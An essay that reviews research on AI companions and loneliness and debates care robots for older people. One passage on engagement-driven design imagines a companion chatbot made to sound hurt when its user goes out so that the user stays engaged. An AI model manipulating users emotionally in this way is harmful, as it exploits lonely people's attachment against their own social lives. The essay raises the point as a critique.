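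The comparison was not perfectly even. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of those in the human condition exchanged contact details afterwards. Most participants were also not very lonely at the start, so there was little room for Sam to help, and few of them can have been in the cycle Prescott describes. The researchers say that AI companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults.

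Li's explanation points to a difference between chatbots and robot pets. An owner can stroke a robot seal and carry it about, and so can at least act out caring for something. Prescott and Robillard mention caregiving as one benefit of robot pets for children. If giving care is what chatbot users are missing, a quiet robot that seems to want attention might relieve loneliness better than a chatbot that talks well but only gives attention. The UBC trial cannot settle this, and a robot does not need the care its owner gives.

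Another trial used Replika, a commercial companion chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with Replika or played word games every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial and reports no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or relationships with other people after 21 days. Some users did report that the chatbot had affected how they dealt with people. Those who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects. Participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot that way, so these links are correlations, even though the trial was randomised.

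Neither trial supports Prescott's hope, but neither found that a chatbot made people lonelier. Evidence of harm comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which researchers asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

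More than 84% of these people said they used AI most often for productivity, so few were looking for a friend. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the AI. Zhao and colleagues therefore found that a useful machine removes a reason to talk to someone, which is one of the steps Prescott and Robillard asked their critics to identify. The effect was small, and participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected how they behaved and what they reported. Still, a home robot that answers questions and gives reminders could also displace conversations, even if its owner feels no affection for it.

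### Surveys of people who already use AI companions

Trials last a few weeks and usually recruit people who had not chosen a companion for themselves. Surveys can reach people who did choose one, but cause and effect are hard to separate in survey results. Loneliness may lead people to a companion, the companion may make them lonelier, or both may be true.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, in *The Rise of AI Companions*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Only 11.8% said they used it mainly for companionship, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48 for those who called it their main purpose). When companionship was the main purpose, the link was stronger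 among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Disclosing more to other people usually goes with greater well-being.

The finding may mean that confiding in a chatbot is bad for people, or that people in distress have more to confide. The second explanation is plausible because 61% of the high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they collected their data at a single point in time.

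Stanford's own account, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), is less careful. It says that users with few friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the researchers didn't measure their loneliness before and after. It also says that intense use was linked to poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the paper, people with smaller networks were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and had lower well-being in general. But the researchers found no evidence that the link between companionship use and well-being depended on network size.

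The paper's figures for intensity of use even show the opposite pattern. Intensive use was linked to higher well-being overall, and the link was stronger among people with fewer close ties. The coefficient was 0.25 for someone with an average-sized network and fell by 0.11 for each standard deviation above that, so it was about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average and 0.14 for someone one above. This fits Prescott's hopes slightly better than the headlines do, although it is only a correlation.

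In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a widely reported paper from Singapore published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan propose that AI companions widen the gap between people with strong relationships and people who are isolated. In their account, people with strong relationships use a companion to supplement them, for instance by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people use it as a substitute and gradually lose social skills through lack of practice. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the paper as a framework built on existing evidence, not a new trial.

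Prescott expects an isolated user to practise social skills with an AI and regain confidence, whereas the Singapore authors expect the user's skills to decay. The Character.AI survey supports the first half of their argument, since people with fewer social ties were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but it does not show that companionship use was worse for them than for anyone else. To decide between the predictions, researchers would have to follow isolated people for months and measure their social skills and friendships as well as their mood.

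Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 adults from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a year, asking about their chatbot use and loneliness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that they surveyed people four times and that greater chatbot use was linked to greater loneliness. According to PsyPost, Folk and Dunn think easy but shallow exchanges with chatbots may crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Repeated surveys are better than a single one at showing what came first, but something else, such as a bereavement or a move, could still have increased both chatbot use and loneliness.

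A 2024 study described by SmarterArticles had more favourable results. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, and thirty said unprompted that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, but it would be wrong to dismiss such reports just because an average effect on loneliness is hard to find.

The closest match to Prescott's mechanism comes from Durham University Business School, where Varqa Shamsi Bahar and colleagues ran one qualitative and four quantitative studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. According to the press release, ResponseSource's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, people who saw their companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive felt a stronger sense of belonging and higher self-esteem, and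 these feelings went with less loneliness. Self-esteem is the part of Prescott's cycle that he thinks a companion can repair, but the cycle ends only when confidence leads people back to each other. The Durham researchers warn that some users may come to prefer AI companions, and Bahar thinks a companion's role should be temporary, for example after a move to a new place.

### Companions designed to prolong use

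A temporary role conflicts with the interests of a company that earns more the longer its customers stay. Prescott warns that AI companions could be designed to make people interact "for longer and longer periods and to keep them coming back", and he suggests that regulation may be needed. Dora Zhao, who worked on both the Character.AI survey and the ChatGPT experiment, says that AI companions are already "designed to promote engagement".

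This is a serious problem for the scaffolding idea, because scaffolding is meant to be temporary. If a companion did what Prescott hopes, its user would spend less time with it and more with friends and neighbours. A firm that charges by the month or sells its users' attention would have a reason to prevent that, perhaps by making the companion sound hurt when its user goes out. A company has less incentive to do this with a robot animal that it sells once and that cannot hold a conversation. The incentive is stronger if the robot needs a subscription, as one that talks through an online language model may well do.

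The Singapore authors' proposals are more specific than Prescott's call for regulation. They want limits on emotionally manipulative features, clear disclosure, age-appropriate design and a required response when a user is in crisis. Zhao and her Stanford colleague Yutong Zhang are considering usage limits and referrals to human support. A fixed time limit would not allow for a housebound person who has no one else to talk to that evening. It would make more sense for makers to check whether their users' contact with other people is rising or falling, and to publish the results.

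## Should robots help to care for older people?

Prescott thinks robots could help with social care as well as companionship. Social care is the British term for help with daily living, such as washing, dressing and cooking. He and Praminda Caleb-Solly, a robotics researcher at the University of the West of England, made the case in *Robotics in Social Care* (2017), a report for the UK-RAS Network, a publicly funded network of British robotics researchers. They proposed a "connected care ecosystem" in which machines in homes, care homes and hospitals would share information about the people they served. For example, someone recovering from a stroke could begin exercises with a rehabilitation robot in hospital and continue them at home.

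Most of the machines would look like furniture or household appliances. One example, made by Prescott's company, was a table that drives itself to a person who has trouble moving. Companion robots would have a smaller role, reminding people to eat or take medicine and giving some of the comfort of a pet. The main aims were to let people live at home for longer and to relieve carers of "dull, repetitive and strenuous work". Prescott and Caleb-Solly did not expect robots to replace carers. They thought robots would not soon match the skill needed to dress or bathe someone, and that a machine's company "will never replace human companionship".

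### The shortage of care

They began their case with the shortage of care. The charity Age UK estimated that nearly 1.2 million older people were not getting the help they needed with essential daily activities, 48% more than in 2010. Public spending on social care in England and Wales had stayed at about £8.3 billion for a decade, a cut of more than a third per older person after inflation and population growth. In 2015/16, 6.8% of posts in the care sector were vacant, and staff turnover was 27.3% a year.

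The vacancy rate later peaked at 10.5% in 2021/22, according to the Care Provider Alliance's *The size and structure of the adult social care sector and workforce* (2025). Peart (2026) reports in *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead* that it has since fallen to 6.2%, or about 96,000 vacant posts in England. That is still about three times the rate in the wider economy.

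So the staff shortage is about as bad as it was when Prescott and Caleb-Solly wrote. Robots can't have contributed much to the recent improvement, because hardly any care homes use them. Vacancies are an imperfect measure of need, because they count only the jobs that employers are trying to fill. Councils with too little money can have few vacancies even when many people go without help. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, described the system as "chronically underfunded", with "widespread unmet need", in *Social care workforce still under strain*.

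### The roadmap to 2035

Prescott and Caleb-Solly set out how care robots might develop if governments and companies invested enough:

| | 2018–2020 | 2021–2025 | 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical help | Looking after the home and some daily activities | Dressing, eating and toileting | Safe, dextrous work in close contact with people |
| Understanding | Recognising people and objects, some dialogue | Grasping preferences, intentions and emotions | Natural conversation based on shared experience |
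| Carers | Advise on design | Train to work with robots | Work in human–robot teams and concentrate on the personal side of care |
| Policy | A long-term national strategy | Large pilots, safety standards, rules on liability and insurance | Affordable robots and a legal right to some face-to-face human care |

In a 2024 interview for Bridgehead Communications' *Robo-care or human touch?*, Prescott called this "quite ambitious" and said "we're still in the first phase". That is fair for physical help, but conversation is already close to what the last column describes.

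In their chapter on ethics, Prescott and Caleb-Solly want lawmakers to protect human contact "alongside the development" of care robots. Oddly, the legal right comes only in the final period of the roadmap, after the large pilots. Care homes could have cut their staff by then.

Prescott and Caleb-Solly suggested several other safeguards in the same chapter. A robot should be able to explain in everyday terms what it is doing and what data it is collecting. People should check its important decisions. Designers should try to keep attachment to a robot from interfering with the rest of a person's life, for instance by making many robots look like ordinary appliances. They also wanted regulators to control robots that try to sell things to their owners at least as strictly as they control online selling.

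### The argument in the BMJ

David Oliver, a hospital consultant who specialises in older patients, challenged the report in the medical journal BMJ. Oliver (2018), in *Will robotic automation solve social care?*, mainly criticised a think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, which had claimed that automation could save 24% of care workers' time. Its lead author had reportedly put the gain to social care at £6 billion. Oliver could find no calculations behind these estimates. The think tank had cited the 2017 report, which he said came from "an interested party" and also lacked detailed evidence. Many people who receive state-funded care are extremely frail and have severe dementia, and Oliver suspected that they might want more human contact.

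In *Robotic automation can improve the lives of people who need social care*, Prescott and Robillard (2019) replied that Oliver had asked the wrong question. They argued that robots would not "solve social care" but could improve people's lives, for example by acting as a "social bridge" to friends and relatives. They agreed that evidence was limited and said the research to demonstrate such effects "lies ahead". They said Britain had spent at most tens of millions of pounds on assistive robots for social care, compared with billions on medical research. They also said there was little evidence that robots made people more isolated.

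Oliver's argument about savings was stronger. Prescott and Caleb-Solly had written that robots should cut costs, but the large trial they cited just before that was of telehealth (remote care by phone or internet), not robots. He was a little unfair about their research plans, since elsewhere in the report they had asked for real-world trials and studies of impact. Too few people had care robots for anyone to have seen much harm or benefit to isolation.

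Later research has not supported the claim about staff time. Rousaki and Hamblin (2024), in *Technology, care, independence and prevention*, describe studies in Japan by Wright, who found that robots made more work for care staff. Staff spent some of their time supporting the robot instead of the residents.

### Human contact and dignity

Sparrow and Sparrow point out that the people who wash, feed and clean for frail older people are often the only people they regularly meet, so even a robot that only cleaned rooms could take away the day's conversation. Staff account for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs, so the Sparrows expect managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intended. They would accept robots that help to lift residents as long as staffing did not fall.

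In *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, Prescott (2013) argued that robots could instead give carers more time to talk to residents by reducing the cleaning they have to do. He added that care homes could then share out human company more usefully, because people with advanced dementia receive a great deal of care and may not benefit most from the contact that comes with it. This argument is risky. Sparrow and Sparrow cite evidence that people with dementia still benefit from social contact, and these residents are also the least able to complain if they lose it.

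Prescott's main safeguard is the legal right to human care, which he said in 2024 could reassure people who fear losing their carers. But a right to "some" face-to-face care is weak, since a five-minute visit once a week might satisfy it. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) more precisely suggested limiting how long a person could be left alone with a robot. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who work at Prescott's university and contributed to the 2017 report, worried that families would use a robot as an excuse to stay away: "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". They also wanted robots to ask permission before moving anyone, because lifting people without asking treats them like objects.

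Critics also say that care by robots is undignified. Prescott and Robillard reply that people use the word "dignity" in several senses and that human carers sometimes mistreat those they look after, so we need to weigh one harm against another. Sharkey and Sharkey give the supporting example of a man in hospital who spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. When his wife complained, a nurse said the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair could have taken him to the toilet when he asked. Some people might also prefer a machine to a stranger for washing and toileting. However, Wright found that many Japanese carers resisted using a lifting robot called Hug because they considered it disrespectful for some tasks.

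### Medicine, privacy and safety

In 2019 the British government imagined robots "ensuring" that older people take their medicine on time, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the idea of ‘care robots’ could be bad news for the elderly* (2019). The word "ensuring" is a problem because if a woman refuses a pill, a robot could remind her, keep reminding her, or report her to a nurse, and at some point help becomes coercion. Prescott raised this risk in the 2024 interview, saying that carers make such judgements all the time and that we underestimate the human intelligence it takes. This suggests that a robot should give the reminder and leave a person to deal with the refusal, although that works only if somebody is available.

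Prescott was less convincing on privacy. He said care robots must become harder to hack, but that the personal data involved was no different from that collected by phones and other devices with cameras. His report with Caleb-Solly describes robots that would track a person's physical, mental and emotional state, using cameras, microphones and sensors around the home. These could record private activities, such as bathing, that few people would let a phone record.

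Physical safety may be the hardest problem to solve. Prescott says physical help is less controversial than social support but harder to provide, because most robots have hard parts and could injure people. Sparrow and Sparrow note that a robot strong enough to lift an adult could also crush one.

### A nursing home with happy residents and no staff

The most serious challenge to Prescott applies even if the robots work well. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a nursing home run entirely by machines. Beds lift the residents, a machine bathes them, and robots chat with them all day. Their relatives visit by video, and no outsider has entered the home for five years. The residents are happy, perhaps happier than they would be with tired and sometimes rude human staff.

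Sparrow still thinks this would be a terrible place to live. He argues that a good life includes recognition, which means other people value us as individuals and as members of a community, and respect, which means they give our aims the same weight as anyone else's. In his view, robots can provide neither, so the residents have lost something important even if they never notice. Prescott judges robots by their effects on people, and Sparrow responds that people can't feel some of the bad effects.

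Prescott could accept all this and still defend robots that work alongside human carers. But Sparrow thinks it naive to expect care homes to spend the money robots save them on more human contact. He adds that supporters of care robots often cite a coming shortage of carers, which robots can relieve only by doing carers' work.

A robot that does a job nobody has applied for doesn't take a carer away from anyone, but it may make it easier for an employer to leave the job badly paid. Sparrow also warns that if governments invest in robots instead of wages, older people may have to choose between a robot and no help. If they then chose the robot, that would be little evidence of what they wanted.

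### Robots or better-funded carers?

Bad human care should be improved, but not necessarily by buying robots. Prescott blamed it partly on poor pay, training and supervision, which governments and employers can improve directly. According to Bridgehead Communications, the humanoid robot Pepper cost £19,000, more than a British care worker earned in a year. A robot should last longer than a year, so this comparison slightly overstates its relative cost, but Pepper can't help someone out of bed as a care worker can.

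Prescott wants governments to set aside a small share of their social care money, less than one per cent, for research, and he argues that more technical work would make caring a better-paid profession. Lifting equipment could also prevent back injuries. In Bridgehead Communications' *Professor Tony Prescott, Sheffield Robotics* (2022), he noted that a typical home-care visit lasts about 15 minutes, all of which may be spent preparing food or helping someone to the bathroom. Automation could leave more of that time for conversation, but the care provider could equally shorten the visit to ten minutes.

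The case for robots is therefore strongest where people might choose a machine even if good human care were available, such as to get to the toilet without a carer's help. It is much weaker where people lack company, because more carers would provide that directly.

### How to judge a slippery slope

Many of these disagreements are about the future. Prescott and Robillard suggest a way to judge such forecasts, which Prescott first proposed in his 2013 paper after a European survey found that 60% of people wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and the disabled. Researchers should ask whether an outcome would be harmful and whether it is likely, and respond accordingly:

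- harmful and likely: work to prevent it;
- beneficial and likely: work to bring it about;
- harmful but unlikely: explain why it probably won't happen;
- beneficial but unlikely: warn people not to expect it.

Prescott wants slippery slope arguments to give a plausible cause for every step, and he uses the example of trees falling in a forest. Even if each falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking over one more, the expected number of fallen trees is only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the chance that at least fifty fall is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%.

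The method can be tried on a care home that buys companion robots and then cuts its staff:

| Step | Why it might happen | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The home buys robots to add to what staff do | Staff have little time to talk, especially at night | High prices and weak evidence of benefit |
| The robots need little attention from staff | A simple robot pet does not need an operator | More complex robots can create extra work |
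| Managers cut hours instead of giving carers more time with residents | Wages are the largest cost | A legal minimum for staffing or human contact |
| Nobody forces the home to restore the hours | Frail residents may be unable to protest, and the robots may reassure families | Relatives, inspectors and voters |

The four steps are not independent, because a home that is short of money is more likely both to cut hours and to resist restoring them. If each step had a 70% chance, multiplying the chances would give about 24% for all four, which would be too low.

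In 2013, Prescott analysed a more extreme outcome, in which robots largely replace carers. He argued that this would require robots that work unsupervised, homes that find no better use for their remaining staff, older people who do nothing to find company elsewhere, and governments that care little about human contact. He thought each of these unlikely, partly because older people are a growing share of voters. This is a reasonable argument that Sparrow's fully automated nursing home is unlikely, but cutting one evening shift requires much less. By Prescott's method, such a cut is likely enough to need preventing. One safeguard would be to give homes public money for robots only if they keep their staffing hours, much as Sparrow and Sparrow propose for lifting machines.

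### Care robots in 2026

Few care homes use robots so far, so few could have made such cuts. Bridgehead Communications reported in 2024 that fewer than one in 1,000 British care homes regularly used a robot like Pepper. Pepper's maker had paused production in 2020 because of low demand. Even in Japan, only about 10% of care homes used any kind of robot, including simple mobility aids.

British projects remain small. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (The Conversation, 2026), by two Cardiff University researchers, describes a trial of robotic pets in West Berkshire's care homes and a scheme in south-west England that offers older people AI companions through an app. None of these systems can wash or dress people, or help them up after a fall. Technology that detects a fall and alerts someone is far more mature.

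The smart-home part of the 2017 plan has made more progress, often with ordinary consumer products. Rousaki and Hamblin describe a trial in which Hampshire County Council gave voice-controlled Amazon devices, which cannot do physical tasks, to 50 adults who received social care. Of these, 72% said the technology improved their lives, and the estimated saving was about £66,300 a year in total, or roughly £1,300 per person.

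The right to human care has also been slow to arrive in Britain. Prescott and Caleb-Solly called for it in 2017, and in 2024 Prescott was still describing it as a law to be introduced. Their roadmap allows until 2035 for this.
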